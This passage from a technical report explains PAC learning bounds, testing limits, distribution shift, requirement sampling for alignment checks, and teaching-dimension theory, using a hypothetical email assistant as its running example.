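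The gap between chosen and random examples is narrower for threshold rules, which add up weights. There are at most 2^100 of these rules on ten features, so about 7,400 random examples are enough. Moving from checklists to threshold rules raises the number of chosen examples for the email rule from five to 512, a factor of about a hundred, but raises the bound for random examples by a factor of less than five. The number of chosen examples grows more because they must determine the label of every borderline message, whereas the PAC learner may get some of them wrong.

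Enough data doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a good rule in reasonable time. Suppose the target is the first bit of an encrypted message, and the unknown key has 128 bits. The bound shows that 9,333 random examples are enough to ensure that any key that fits them predicts this bit with at most 1% error. But if the encryption is secure, no feasible computation finds such a key. Valiant used the probable existence of secure encryption to argue that some rules are easy to apply but infeasible to learn.

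### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Counting the rules in a class is useless if the class is infinite, as it is when a cut-off can be any real number. Blumer and colleagues illustrate this with the concept "medium build", which they define for men as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5 feet 4 and 6 feet. On a chart of weight and height, the target is a rectangle, and the learner chooses the smallest rectangle that contains all the yes examples.

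This rectangle always lies inside the target, so the learner can be wrong only near the target's four edges. Along each edge, we can mark a strip that contains a random man with probability ε/4. If the sample includes a man in each strip, the learner's rectangle leaves out only parts of the strips, and its error is at most ε. A sample of (4/ε) · ln(4/δ) men is enough to include a man in every strip with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the sample needs 2,397 men to meet this bound.

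The VC dimension extends this to other infinite classes. On *m* situations, a class of VC dimension *d* can produce at most as many different labellings as there are ways to choose up to *d* of the *m* situations. For *d* = 1 and *m* = 1,000, that is 1,001 labellings out of 2^1000. Rules that give the same labels on the sample can be treated together, so the number of labellings takes over the role of |C| in a longer version of the proof. Blumer and colleagues proved that every consistent learner succeeds with

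*m* ≥ max( (4/ε) · log₂(2/δ), (8*d*/ε) · log₂(13/ε) )

random examples. For rectangles, *d* is 4 and the formula gives about 33,100, far more than the direct argument needs. But for threshold rules on a thousand features, it gives about 8.3 million examples, while the bound that counts rules gives at least 34 million.

If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size works for every target and every source. Even with only two possible rules, a learner can need many random examples if the rules rarely disagree, as the two bill-paying rules in the previous section do. If they disagree on one situation in a hundred, the learner needs at least 456 examples to keep the risk of a wrong guess at 1%.

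### Wrong labels and missing rules

These bounds assume that every label is correct and that the target is in the class. If the user sometimes approves a message by mistake, or makes an exception that no checklist can express, then every checklist may disagree with some of the examples. The learner can then only pick the checklist that makes the fewest mistakes on them, and the guarantee is that its error is at most ε above that of the best checklist. With ε = 1%, if the best checklist is wrong on 5% of messages, the learner may be wrong on 6%.

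The number of examples now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. As Skalse explains, this applies to every class with a finite VC dimension, and no learning method can avoid it in the worst case. One mismatch eliminates a rule when the labels are correct and the target is in the class, but with noisy labels the learner has to compare how often different rules are wrong, and halving the uncertainty in a frequency takes four times as many observations. For the checklists, about 78,000 random examples are enough to be 99% confident that no rule's true error exceeds its error on the sample by more than 0.01. Fewer are enough when the best rule makes few mistakes.

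### What "approximately" allows

An error rate measures how often mistakes happen, not how much harm they do. An assistant that handles 200 messages a day with an error rate of 1% makes about two mistakes a day. It might hold back two harmless replies or send two unapproved contracts, and both outcomes count the same under the PAC guarantee.

For some classes of rules, the developer can at least choose which kind of mistake the learner makes. Valiant's original definition required that the learned rule never accept a case the target rejects. A learner of checklists can satisfy this requirement by keeping every condition that all the accepted examples meet. These always include the target's conditions, so the learned checklist is at least as strict as the target and can err only by rejecting cases the target accepts.

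This protection doesn't depend on where the messages come from, but it requires correct labels and a target rule that is a checklist. A single unapproved draft labelled yes by mistake permanently removes the approval condition.

### 300,000 tests without a failure

Testing a finished system is the simplest case of the calculation, because there is only one rule to consider, so ln|C| is zero. If the system's failure rate is *p*, it passes all *m* random tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 3/*m*, since ln 20 is about 3. After *m* tests without a failure, 3/*m* is therefore a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

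After 300,000 random tests without a failure, the upper limit is therefore 1 in 100,000. If people use the system a billion times, up to 10,000 failures would be compatible with this limit. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't establish that. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure. A single failure among the 300,000 tests would raise the limit to about 1 in 63,000.

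The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this system is below the limit. The calculation also requires the developer to have settled on the system before testing it. If a learner had used the same 300,000 examples to pick one of the 59,049 checklists, the limit would be about 1 in 21,000.

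A developer who knows which cases are dangerous can run far fewer tests by sampling those cases separately. Suppose one message in a thousand is an unapproved draft that meets the other two conditions. If the assistant handles 300 random messages of this kind correctly, its failure rate on them is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. Such failures then affect at most 1 in 100,000 of all messages. Establishing the same limit by sampling from all messages would take 300,000 tests. But this method works only for dangers the developer has thought of.

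### When the situations change

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong when the source of situations changes. A network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top-left pixel of every training photo happens to be red. Two rules fit all the training photos. One always gives the right answer, and the other gives the right answer when that pixel is red but the wrong one on any new photo where it is yellow. Both rules have zero error on the original source, so the PAC guarantee gives no reason to prefer either.

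If the old and new sources overlap, extra examples can make up for the change. Aaronson and colleagues measure the overlap by dividing how often a group of situations occurred in training by how often it occurs in use. Their measure, *r*, is the smallest such ratio among all groups that make up at least a share ε of the new situations. A rule with an error of at most *r*ε on the old source has an error of at most ε on the new one, so *r*ε replaces ε in the bounds. For example, if unapproved drafts rise from one message in a thousand to one in ten, and no other group has a smaller ratio, *r* is 0.01. The learner then needs about 156,000 random examples instead of 1,560. If some group never occurred in training, *r* can be zero, and then no number of examples is enough.

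Aaronson and colleagues prove a more useful result for rules that depend on few features. How often the learned rule and the target give different answers depends only on the features that at least one of them uses, so the guarantee still holds if the joint distribution of those features stays the same, however much the other features change. Limiting the number of features a rule can use also reduces the number of examples needed. With a thousand features available, the bound is about 110,000 examples for all checklists and about 2,600 for checklists with at most three conditions.

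The condition covers the features in the learned rule as well as those in the target. Suppose the user approved every draft written in office hours during training and no others. The checklist "known recipient, no attachment, office hours" then fits every example and has only three items. If the user later leaves some office-hours drafts unapproved, the assistant still sends them. The guarantee no longer applies because the joint distribution of approval and office hours has changed.

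A preference for rules with few features also depends on how the situations are described. Aaronson and colleagues discuss the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word for things that are green until a certain date and blue afterwards. In ordinary terms, "emeralds are green" depends on one feature and "emeralds are grue" on two, because it also involves the date. For people whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", the count would be reversed. Aaronson and colleagues extend their theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of features. The result then no longer depends on some arbitrary choices of description, but the learner still has to start with a suitable one.

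A small experiment trained models on US census data from California to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then tested them on other people in California and in Texas. Accuracy in California rose as the models used more of the 711 available columns, but accuracy in Texas was highest at about 101 columns. This fits the theory, although the experiment didn't check whether the theorem's conditions held.

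Online learning, another part of learning theory, doesn't assume that examples come from a fixed source. The learner labels each situation before hearing the correct answer. If it follows the majority of the remaining checklists, each mistake removes at least half of them, so it makes at most 15 mistakes on any sequence of messages, even one that an opponent chooses. But the bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so one may fall on a decision that matters far more than the rest if nothing like it has come up before. An AI system that has to apply a concept reliably in new situations needs protection against a mistake on that particular decision, and a limit on the error rate or the total number of mistakes doesn't provide it.

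### Sampling requirements as well as examples

A developer usually wants several things from a system, and a single error rate lets success at one make up for failure at another. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes sampling the requirements as well as the examples, an approach it calls Aligned-PAC learning. Each requirement has a loss function that scores the system's behaviour, a source of situations, and a threshold that the average loss must not exceed. One requirement for the email assistant might be that it sends at most 0.1% of unapproved drafts. The requirements are drawn from their own distribution, and the goal is a system that violates as few of them as possible.

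The main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. The model can improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving more accurately, even while it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. If ordinary driving and hazard avoidance are separate requirements, then once the car drives well enough on ordinary roads, further improvement there no longer makes up for collisions. The hazard requirement can also have a large weight, however rare hazards are on real roads.

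Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua first ask how to check a finished system. They take the amount by which its average loss exceeds each threshold, square it, and average the squares over the requirements. The misalignment gap is this average over all possible requirements minus the average over the training requirements. A large gap means that success in training was misleading. If all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, their Theorem 1 shows that a simple procedure estimates the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, using

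*N* = 8 · ln(4/δ)/ε² requirements and *k* = 1/ε examples for each, both rounded up.

The tester draws *N* fresh requirements and, separately, *N* training requirements, with repeats allowed among the latter. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, *N* is 3,506 and each draw uses ten examples, so the 7,012 draws use 70,120 examples in total.

The number of examples per requirement matters because small samples exaggerate violations. Suppose a requirement allows a system to fail half the time, and the system fails exactly that often. In ten examples it will sometimes fail six or seven times, which counts as a violation. Samples with three or four failures don't offset this, because they count as zero rather than as negative violations. The average squared violation in samples of ten is therefore 0.0125, although the true value is zero. Adding requirements doesn't remove this bias, but using more examples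 for each one reduces it.

An accuracy of 0.1 is coarse on this scale. A system that exceeds the threshold of every new requirement by 0.3 has an average squared violation of only 0.09, so even if it met every training requirement, the estimated gap could be zero.

A second method, the multilevel estimator, tests most requirements on very few examples and uses larger samples on a few of them to correct the bias. The number of examples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that 1/ε² is the best possible rate. At ordinary accuracies, though, the simple method needs fewer examples. With the constants in their proof, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the multilevel estimator needs about four million examples and a million fresh requirements. It needs fewer examples than the simple method only when ε is below about 0.0015, where both need about 20 billion.

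A developer who only wants to know whether a system passes or fails can use a test that needs fewer examples. If the system passes 60 random requirements, with 35 examples for each, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that it exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 10% of requirements. As with the rule of three, small limits require many examples. Lowering the 10% to 1 in 100,000 takes about 600,000 requirements and 21 million examples. A system that only just meets its thresholds will often fail the test by chance.

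### Checking a system and training one

All these numbers apply to checking a system that the developer fixed before the check. They don't depend on how complex the system is or how it learned. If the developer uses the results to improve the system or to choose between versions, the next check needs fresh requirements or a calculation that accounts for the selection.

How many requirements a system must train on to satisfy new ones is still an open question. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method for satisfying the training requirements. It trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements that model does badly on, then trains another, and repeats. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it runs. The method assumes that some single model satisfies every requirement by some margin, and that each round of training gets close enough to the best possible result for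 the current weights. With 100 requirements, a usable margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees success after about 24,400 rounds of training.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that every guarantee depends on the distribution of requirements, which somebody has to supply. Thousands of near-duplicates may leave an important part of the developer's intention untested. The distribution also determines how much each requirement counts. If it generates "never forward medical records" only once in 10,000 draws, a system can violate it completely and still be well within the bound.

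One suggestion is to have an AI agent write the requirements and search for missing ones, but the agent may have the same blind spots as the system it tests. An agent that adapts its requirements to the system's failures might find more problems, but the theorems don't cover this case because they assume a fixed distribution.

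## When the learner knows the examples were chosen to help

In the earlier sections, the learner used each example only to discard rules. A learner can also consider why the developer chose that example. Suppose the developer shows only the two permitted messages out of the five that specify the email rule. They agree on the three required features and differ on the other seven, so eight checklists still fit. But a developer who wanted the assistant to ignore attachments would probably have varied that feature too. A learner that reasons this way settles on the correct checklist, which has all three conditions.

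In *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) begin with a similar pair of examples. They ask how many fewer examples a teacher and a learner need if each assumes the other is cooperative, and when their cooperation becomes a code.

### Where help becomes collusion

Researchers have no single definition of collusion, but most use a criterion that Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed in 1996. It has two parts:

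- The teacher's examples for a rule all carry the labels that the rule gives them.
- If the learner names the rule after seeing these examples, it also names the rule after seeing any larger set of examples that the rule fits.

Extra correct examples therefore never make the learner abandon the right answer. The code from the first section, in which an ordered pair of messages stands for a checklist's number, fails this test because adding a message in front of the pair changes the number. The lesson with two permitted messages passes if the learner always picks the strictest checklist that fits. Every checklist that fits the two messages uses no conditions beyond the three shared ones, and further correct examples can't exclude the target, so the target remains the strictest one that fits.

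### Teaching the easiest rules first

Suppose a class contains 1,024 rules that each permit a different message, plus "never send". Its teaching dimension is 1,024 only because "never send" takes that many examples to specify. Every other rule takes one example, the message it permits. Zilles and colleagues point out that a learner with a cooperative teacher could guess "never send" after one message labelled "no", because the teacher would have shown the permitted message if there were one.

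Frank Balbach formalised part of this reasoning in 2008 with a learner that counts the examples. If every other rule takes one example, a learner shown two can conclude that the rule is "never send". When "never send" is added to the checklists, counting reduces the number of examples needed to teach it from 1,024 to 12, because every other checklist takes at most 11. The other checklists need as many examples as before.

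The recursive teaching dimension (RTD) goes further. To compute it:

1. Find the rules with the smallest teaching sets and note the size of those sets.
2. Remove these rules from the class.
3. Repeat with the rules that remain until none are left.

The RTD is the largest size noted along the way. If *C*₀ is the whole class and *C*ᵢ is what remains after *i* rounds, then

RTD(*C*) = max over *i* of ( min over *c* in *C*ᵢ of the size of the smallest teaching set for *c* within *C*ᵢ ).

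In the class above, the first round removes the 1,024 single-message rules, which need one example each. "Never send" is then the only rule left and needs no examples, so the RTD is 1. In the class of 13 rules mentioned earlier, where the hardest rule needs five examples, Mansouri and Zilles calculate an RTD of 3.

Zilles and colleagues proved that the checklists, including "never send", have an RTD of 2 whenever there are two or more features. With ten features, the rounds go as follows.

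| Round | Rules that leave the class | Number of rules | Examples for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no conditions ("always send") | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | one condition | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | two conditions | 180 | 2 |
| 4 | three conditions, including the email rule | 960 | 2 |
| 5 to 10 | four to nine conditions | 56,864 | 2 |
| 11 | ten conditions | 1,024 | 1 |
| 12 | "never send" | 1 | 0 |

The two examples are always messages that the rule permits, and they differ on every feature the rule doesn't mention. Any other checklist that fits both examples has fewer conditions, so it was removed in an earlier round.

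No method, including a code, can do better, because the counting bound requires two examples for some checklist. Every pair of different permitted messages identifies exactly one checklist, the one that requires whatever the two messages share. For the email rule, there are 64 such pairs.

Recursive teaching always meets the Goldman–Mathias criterion, because two different rules can't both fit a set of examples that contains both their teaching sets. The teaching set of whichever rule left the class first excludes every other rule still in the class at that point, including the second rule. If both left in the same round, each teaching set excludes the other rule.

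### Learners with an order of preference

The learner can rank the rules in advance, instead of working through the rounds, and choose the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. In preference-based teaching, a model that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2017, the examples for a target must exclude every other rule that the learner doesn't rank below it. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples that the hardest rule requires under the best possible ranking. For finite classes it equals the RTD, and a best ranking places rules that leave the class later above those that leave earlier. For checklists, a best ranking puts "never send" first and then prefers more conditions to fewer.

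The number of examples depends heavily on the ranking. A learner that prefers checklists with fewer conditions needs four examples for the email rule: one permitted message and three that each fail a different condition. It needs none for "always send" but still 11 for a checklist with ten conditions.

*Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* compares recursive teaching to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. For checklists, this comparison holds only if "simpler" doesn't mean "shorter", because the ranking that needs only two examples favours the longest checklist that fits. But preferring shorter checklists has an advantage described in the previous section, which is that rules that use few features can keep working when the situations come from a different source. So a developer can't assume that a learner built to generalise well will also have the ranking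 that makes it easiest to teach.

### Conventions without a ranking

Some conventions need even fewer examples and still meet the criterion. Suppose the assistant may send during two consecutive quarters of the day, such as morning and afternoon. There are four such rules, and every labelled example fits two of them, so the teaching dimension and the RTD are both 2. But if the teacher and learner agree that the teacher shows only the earlier of the two quarters, one example is enough, because "Morning: yes" then means morning and afternoon.

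No ranking produces this convention. After "morning: yes", the learner must prefer "morning and afternoon" to "night and morning". After "afternoon: yes", it must prefer "afternoon and evening" to "morning and afternoon". The preferences continue this way around the clock and form a cycle.

In *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) worked out how much such conventions can reduce the number of examples needed. Two rules clash if each fits the examples the teacher would show for the other. The non-clashing teaching dimension (NCTD) is the smallest *m* for which a teacher can assign at most *m* examples to every rule without any clash.

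Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that no method that meets the Goldman–Mathias criterion can have a smaller maximum number of examples than the best method without clashes. If two rules clash, both fit the combined set of their examples, and the criterion would require the learner to name both. If no two rules clash, the learner can look for a rule that fits everything it has seen and whose assigned examples are all present, because there is never more than one such rule.

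For the class of all 2^1024 email rules, non-clashing teaching reduces the number of examples from 1,024 to 512. The teacher groups the messages into pairs and uses this table to choose which message to show from each pair.

| Correct labels for messages A and B | Example |
|---|---|
| A no, B no | A: no |
| A yes, B no | B: no |
| A no, B yes | B: yes |
| A yes, B yes | A: yes |

The number can't go below 512. If two rules differ on only one message, at least one rule's examples must include that message, or the two rules would clash. Each rule differs from 1,024 others in this way, so the average number of examples per rule is at least half of that. With ordinary teaching sets, the examples for both rules in every such pair must include the message.

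A teacher who can use both labels can need far fewer examples. Ganian, Khazaliya and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*, mention rules that permit all the points on a circle within some distance of a chosen point. Two examples are enough for any such rule if the teacher can use both labels, but if the teacher can use only examples labelled yes, the number needed grows without limit as the circle gets larger.

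### Does the criterion draw the line in the right place?

The 512-example method meets the Goldman–Mathias criterion, but it looks a lot like a code. The learner takes "A: no" to mean that B is forbidden too only because it and the teacher have agreed on this. Zilles and colleagues had earlier proposed a definition under which a method must not depend on the order or names of the situations and rules, or on which of a situation's labels counts as yes. That definition excludes the pairing method, because the learner interprets "A: no" and "B: no" differently although A and B differ only in name.

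It also allows a method that the Goldman–Mathias criterion rules out. In subset teaching, the teacher shows only enough of a rule's teaching set for the learner to tell which rule it belongs to. For the rules in the first section that permit files of up to *k* megabytes, the teaching set for a limit of 4 is "4 megabytes: yes" and "5 megabytes: no". No other rule's teaching set contains "5 megabytes: no", so that example alone could convey the limit. But if the developer then adds the correct example "3 megabytes: yes", the learner can't tell whether the limit is 4 or 3, because the added example alone could convey a limit of 3.

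Zilles and colleagues argue that the Goldman–Mathias criterion may be too strict for cooperative settings, where a learner can reasonably assume that every example was chosen for a reason. Oddly, a larger class can be easier to teach with their method, subset teaching. If each rule permits one or two of 1,024 messages, the hardest rule takes 1,023 examples to teach. If the class also includes the rule "never send", the hardest rule takes two.

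The Goldman–Mathias criterion is useful to developers because they often add examples after the first lesson. A method that meets the criterion still works after these additions, as long as the labels are correct.

### Learners that pick the most probable rule

A learner can also need fewer examples if it compares probabilities. Simon and Telle (2023), in *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching*, study learners that treat the examples as a random sample, even though a teacher chose them. A MAP ("maximum a posteriori") learner picks the most probable rule, based on each rule's prior probability and its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing these examples if that rule is the target. An MLE ("maximum likelihood") learner uses only the likelihood. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that leads the learner to pick the target.

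Suppose the learner assumes that permitted examples are drawn at random from all the messages the rule permits. The email rule permits 128 messages, so each has a probability of 1/128. A checklist that drops one of the conditions permits 256. After two permitted messages, the likelihood of the email rule is four times that of each such checklist and 64 times that of "always send". An MLE learner therefore reaches the email rule from the same two messages as before, because the messages would be less likely to share three features if those features didn't matter.

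A prior can change the number of messages needed. If each additional condition makes a checklist ten times less probable at the start, two messages are no longer enough, because each permitted message only doubles the support for a condition. Four messages multiply that support by 16, which makes the email rule the most probable checklist. A MAP learner then picks the right rule, even though it gives that rule a probability of only about 23%, with the rest spread over the seven looser checklists.

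Simon and Telle proved that when the learner has the probabilities that make teaching easiest, an MLE learner needs the same number of examples as a MAP learner, or one more.

### RTD and VC dimension

Like the teaching dimension, the RTD can be far smaller than the VC dimension. For the checklists with "never send", the RTD is 2, while the VC dimension is at least 10. The bound of 10 comes from ten messages that each lack a different feature and have all the others. A checklist can forbid any selection of these messages by requiring the features that the selected ones lack.

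In the other direction, the VC dimension limits the RTD. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, proved that a finite class of VC dimension *d* satisfies

RTD(*C*) ≤ 39.3752 *d*² − 3.6330 *d*.

The proof only has to establish the bound for the easiest rule in every class of VC dimension *d*, because removing rules never increases the VC dimension. It fixes the labels of a few situations so that as few rules as possible remain, and shows that the remaining rules produce fewer different labellings on small groups of situations. It repeats this until one rule is left. The number of steps and the largest number of examples in a step both grow in proportion to *d*, so the bound is proportional to *d*².

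The constants are too large to be useful to a developer. For *d* = 2, the formula gives an upper limit of 150 examples. Chen and colleagues had already shown that six are enough, and no known class with *d* = 2 needs more than three. The open conjecture mentioned earlier, that a constant times *d* examples are enough for the easiest rule in any class, would mean that the RTD is also at most a constant times *d*. Hu and colleagues note that a large class of randomly chosen rules almost always has an RTD below its VC dimension.

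The RTD never exceeds the VC dimension for several kinds of class, including those with VC dimension 1 and those where combining any two rules with AND gives another rule in the class, as with checklists and "never send". Manfred Warmuth discovered the smallest class where the RTD does exceed the VC dimension, which has ten rules on five situations. If the situations are five time slots arranged in a circle, then for each pair of neighbouring slots, one rule permits only that pair and another permits the pair and the slot opposite.

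The VC dimension of Warmuth's class is 2. Any two slots can take all four combinations of labels, but no three can take all eight, because no rule permits three slots in a row and no rule forbids three slots that aren't in a row. Its RTD is 3. At least two rules fit any two labelled slots the teacher shows, so no rule has a teaching set of two examples. Other known classes have an RTD of 5/3 times their VC dimension, and nobody has found a higher ratio.

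### Is the NCTD ever larger than the VC dimension?

Since the NCTD is never larger than the RTD, the quadratic bound applies to it too. But Kirkpatrick and colleagues found no class where the NCTD exceeds the VC dimension. In Warmuth's class, both are 2. The teacher can avoid clashes there by showing both slots for a rule that permits only a pair. For a rule that permits three slots, the teacher shows the lone slot and the later of the two neighbouring slots, going clockwise.

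Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, claim to prove that no finite class is an exception. In a class of VC dimension *d*, each round of their method checks every possible labelling of every choice of *d* situations. If only one remaining rule fits a labelled set, that set becomes the rule's examples. The method then removes all rules that received examples and starts the next round. Lemma 2 states that every round finds at least one labelled set that only one remaining rule fits.

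If the lemma were true, the RTD could never exceed the VC dimension either, because each rule would need at most *d* examples to distinguish it from the rules that remain. Warmuth's class is a counterexample. The method can't remove even one of its ten rules with two examples, because every labelled pair of slots fits two or three of them.

The proof of the lemma assumes that if every labelled set of *d* situations fits at least two rules, the VC dimension must be at least *d* + 1. That would require a single further situation on which the fitting rules differ for every labelling. In Warmuth's class, the two rules that permit slots 1 and 2 differ only on slot 4, while the two that forbid slots 1 and 2 differ only on slots 3 and 5, so no slot separates both pairs. This diagnosis is this report's own and not a published objection, but anyone can check it from the description of the ten rules.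 It shows a gap in the proof but does not show that the claim is false. Liu and Li's version of 2 April 2026 contains no correction.

Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, still called the question open and didn't cite Liu and Li. They settled it for one family of classes, which can be pictured as maps where each rule permits deliveries in one district and all the districts that border it. They proved that two examples per rule are always enough to avoid clashes in these classes. This doesn't exceed the VC dimension when the VC dimension is 2 or more. When it is 1, the RTD is at most 1, and therefore so is the NCTD.

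The proof starts with a district that has at most four neighbours, so at most five rules centre on it or on one of its neighbours. Any five rules can avoid clashing with one example each. The teacher gives each of these rules a second example, the district itself labelled yes, which separates them from all the other rules. The teacher then sets the district and its neighbours aside and repeats the procedure with the rest of the map. If every remaining district has at least five neighbours, a similar argument works for a suitable district with exactly five.

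This description covers every finite class if the borders can form any network and the class may include only some of the districts' rules. The result for maps is therefore a special case of the open question. Khazaliya and Kuske showed that, even on maps, deciding whether one example per rule is enough is NP-complete when the class may leave out some districts' rules. By contrast, Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that a computer can check in linear time whether the RTD is 1.

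### When teacher and learner have different conventions

These savings depend on the teacher and learner sharing a convention. Suppose the developer shows the two permitted messages from the start of this section to a learner that prefers fewer conditions. "Always send" fits both messages and has no conditions, so the learner chooses it, and the assistant sends unapproved files to strangers. If the developer instead takes the four messages meant for that learner and shows them to one that prefers more conditions, the assistant will send only the one permitted message it has seen. The five-message teaching set needs no shared convention because its extra examples make it work for both learners.

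Neither learner can detect the mismatch from the examples, because the wrong rule fits all of them. After two messages, the learner that follows a convention has already chosen one checklist, while a learner that tracks every remaining checklist would know that eight are left and could ask about the unapproved drafts.

Some conventions are arbitrary. To teach "morning and afternoon", the teacher could show either the earlier quarter or the later one. If the teacher shows the earlier quarter but the learner expects the later one, the learner hears "morning: yes" and concludes "night and morning".

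A learner can also be wrong about whether anyone chose the examples. Suppose a learner that prefers rules with more conditions sees two permitted messages from its user's ordinary mail, where all permitted messages are equally common. The two messages agree on each irrelevant feature half the time, so the learner adds 3.5 unnecessary conditions on average and finds the email rule in only one of 128 cases. After ten permitted messages, there is about a 99% chance that it has dropped all the unnecessary conditions. Until it drops them, the assistant is too strict, but a learner with a different ranking could be too permissive.

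Zilles and colleagues point out that a person and a machine may be unable to agree on an order because they represent rules differently. Copies of one language model may have more in common, and a later section describes how traits can pass between them through unrelated data. A developer may not know which features the assistant registers. If the developer wrote both messages on a Tuesday, an assistant that registers the day of the week and assumes every shared feature is deliberate will send email only on Tuesdays.

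## Infinite rule classes and what makes finite specification possible again

The email rule has a finite teaching set in every class that contains it, because a developer can always show all 1,024 messages. Showing every case is impossible when a rule depends on a continuous quantity. Suppose the assistant gives each incoming email a spam score between 0 and 1 and should quarantine those that score 0.6 or higher. The class of all such cut-off rules has a VC dimension of only 1, yet no finite set of labelled examples singles out the rule with the cut-off at 0.6.

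### A cut-off on a continuous scale

The example "0.6: yes" rules out every higher cut-off. To rule out lower ones, the developer can show "0.59: no", but the cut-off could still be 0.595. Adding "0.599: no" still allows 0.5995, and so on. Any finite set of examples leaves infinitely many possible cut-offs between the highest score labelled no and the lowest score labelled yes. Two examples were enough for file sizes in whole megabytes because no permitted size lies between 4 and 5.

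Allowing only fractions doesn't help. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* describes a class in which the situations and cut-offs can be any fraction. A computer could list these rules one after another, and the VC dimension is still 1, but no rule has a finite teaching set. A teaching set for the cut-off 0.6 must contain infinitely many fractions approaching 0.6 from below.

In a finite class with a VC dimension of 1, there is always a rule that takes at most one example to specify, so recursive teaching can begin with that rule. In the class of fractions, recursive teaching can't remove even a first rule.

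An infinite class can still be easy to teach. If each rule permits exactly one whole number, the teaching dimension is 1. Beros, Gao and Zilles (2016), in *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models*, point out that adding "never", the rule that permits no number, makes the teaching dimension infinite, but only because "never" itself has no finite teaching set. The teaching dimension can also be infinite when every rule has a finite teaching set, if the sets grow without limit. This happens with modal formulas that use only AND and "possibly", because longer formulas can take more and more examples. A developer can therefore learn little about a particular target from an infinite teaching dimension.

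When a learner chooses its own questions, no fixed number of membership queries is always enough to identify a rule from an infinite class, because *m* queries can distinguish at most 2^*m* rules. Beros and colleagues proved the corresponding result that the extended teaching dimension is finite only for finite classes.

### When nobody can decide whether the number is finite

A short argument settled whether these teaching dimensions are finite, but Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, proved that no general method can do this for every class, even when a computer can work out every label of every rule. The proof builds a class from an arbitrary computer program. The situations are the whole numbers from 0 upwards. A rule may label any finite set of numbers yes, provided that for each number *n* in the set, the program is still running after *n* steps. There are two cases.

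- If the program stops after 20 steps, only the numbers 0 to 19 can have the label yes. The class contains 2^20 rules and its teaching dimension is 20.
- If the program runs forever, every finite selection of numbers is a rule. Any finite set of examples leaves the label of some other number open, so no rule has a finite teaching set.

An algorithm that could always decide whether the teaching dimension is finite could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

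The same difficulty can arise for a single rule in a simple class, such as all whole-number cut-offs together with "never". In this class, only "never" has no finite teaching set. One rule in the class labels *n* yes if a certain program has stopped within *n* steps. If the program stops after 20 steps, "19: no" and "20: yes" specify the rule. If the program never stops, the rule is "never". Anyone can compute the label of *n* by running the program for *n* steps, without knowing whether it ever stops.

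Caro also proved a version for formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. Each number stands for a pair of theorems of one such system, and a rule may label a number yes only if one theorem in the pair is the negation of the other. If the system is consistent, no such pair exists, so the class contains only "never" and its teaching dimension is 0. If the system is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including infinitely many contradictory pairs, and the teaching dimension is infinite. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that this teaching dimension is finite, although a stronger system may be able to.

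These theorems rule out a method that works for every class. The question can still be settled for particular classes, and developers with finitely many situations are unaffected because the teaching dimension is then always finite. Knowing that the teaching dimension is finite may not be much use, because it can still be very large. In Caro's construction, it is a trillion if the program stops after a trillion steps.

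Beros and colleagues measured how far the question of whether a class has a finite teaching dimension is from being decidable. They considered classes where a program lists the situations each rule permits but may never show that a rule forbids one. We can state that a program halts with one "there is": there is a step at which it halts. Stating that such a class has a finite teaching dimension takes five alternating uses of "there is" and "for every", and no simpler form is enough. Even a device that could tell whether any given program halts couldn't always decide whether the teaching dimension is finite.

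### Accepting a small error

Identifying a cut-off exactly takes infinitely many examples, but two chosen examples can bring the learner as close as the developer likes. Random examples work too, because the VC dimension is finite. An error of at most 1% with 99% confidence takes no more than 528 random emails, by the same argument as for the rectangles of weight and height. The general bound in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, which uses only the VC dimension, gives about 5,900.

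The remaining error lies right next to the cut-off. If the assistant has learned 0.601 instead of 0.6, very little ordinary mail falls between the two. But spammers can adjust their messages until some get through and then aim all their mail at that gap, so the error rate on past mail doesn't limit how much future spam the assistant could miss.

Accepting a small error also helps a teacher in Caro's class when the program runs forever. If the teacher knows how often each number comes up, showing the numbers that make up 99% of cases is enough to keep the error to at most 1%. This set of numbers is always finite, but its size depends on the source of the cases. No single number of examples is enough for every source, because this class has an infinite VC dimension.

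### Knowing the training algorithm

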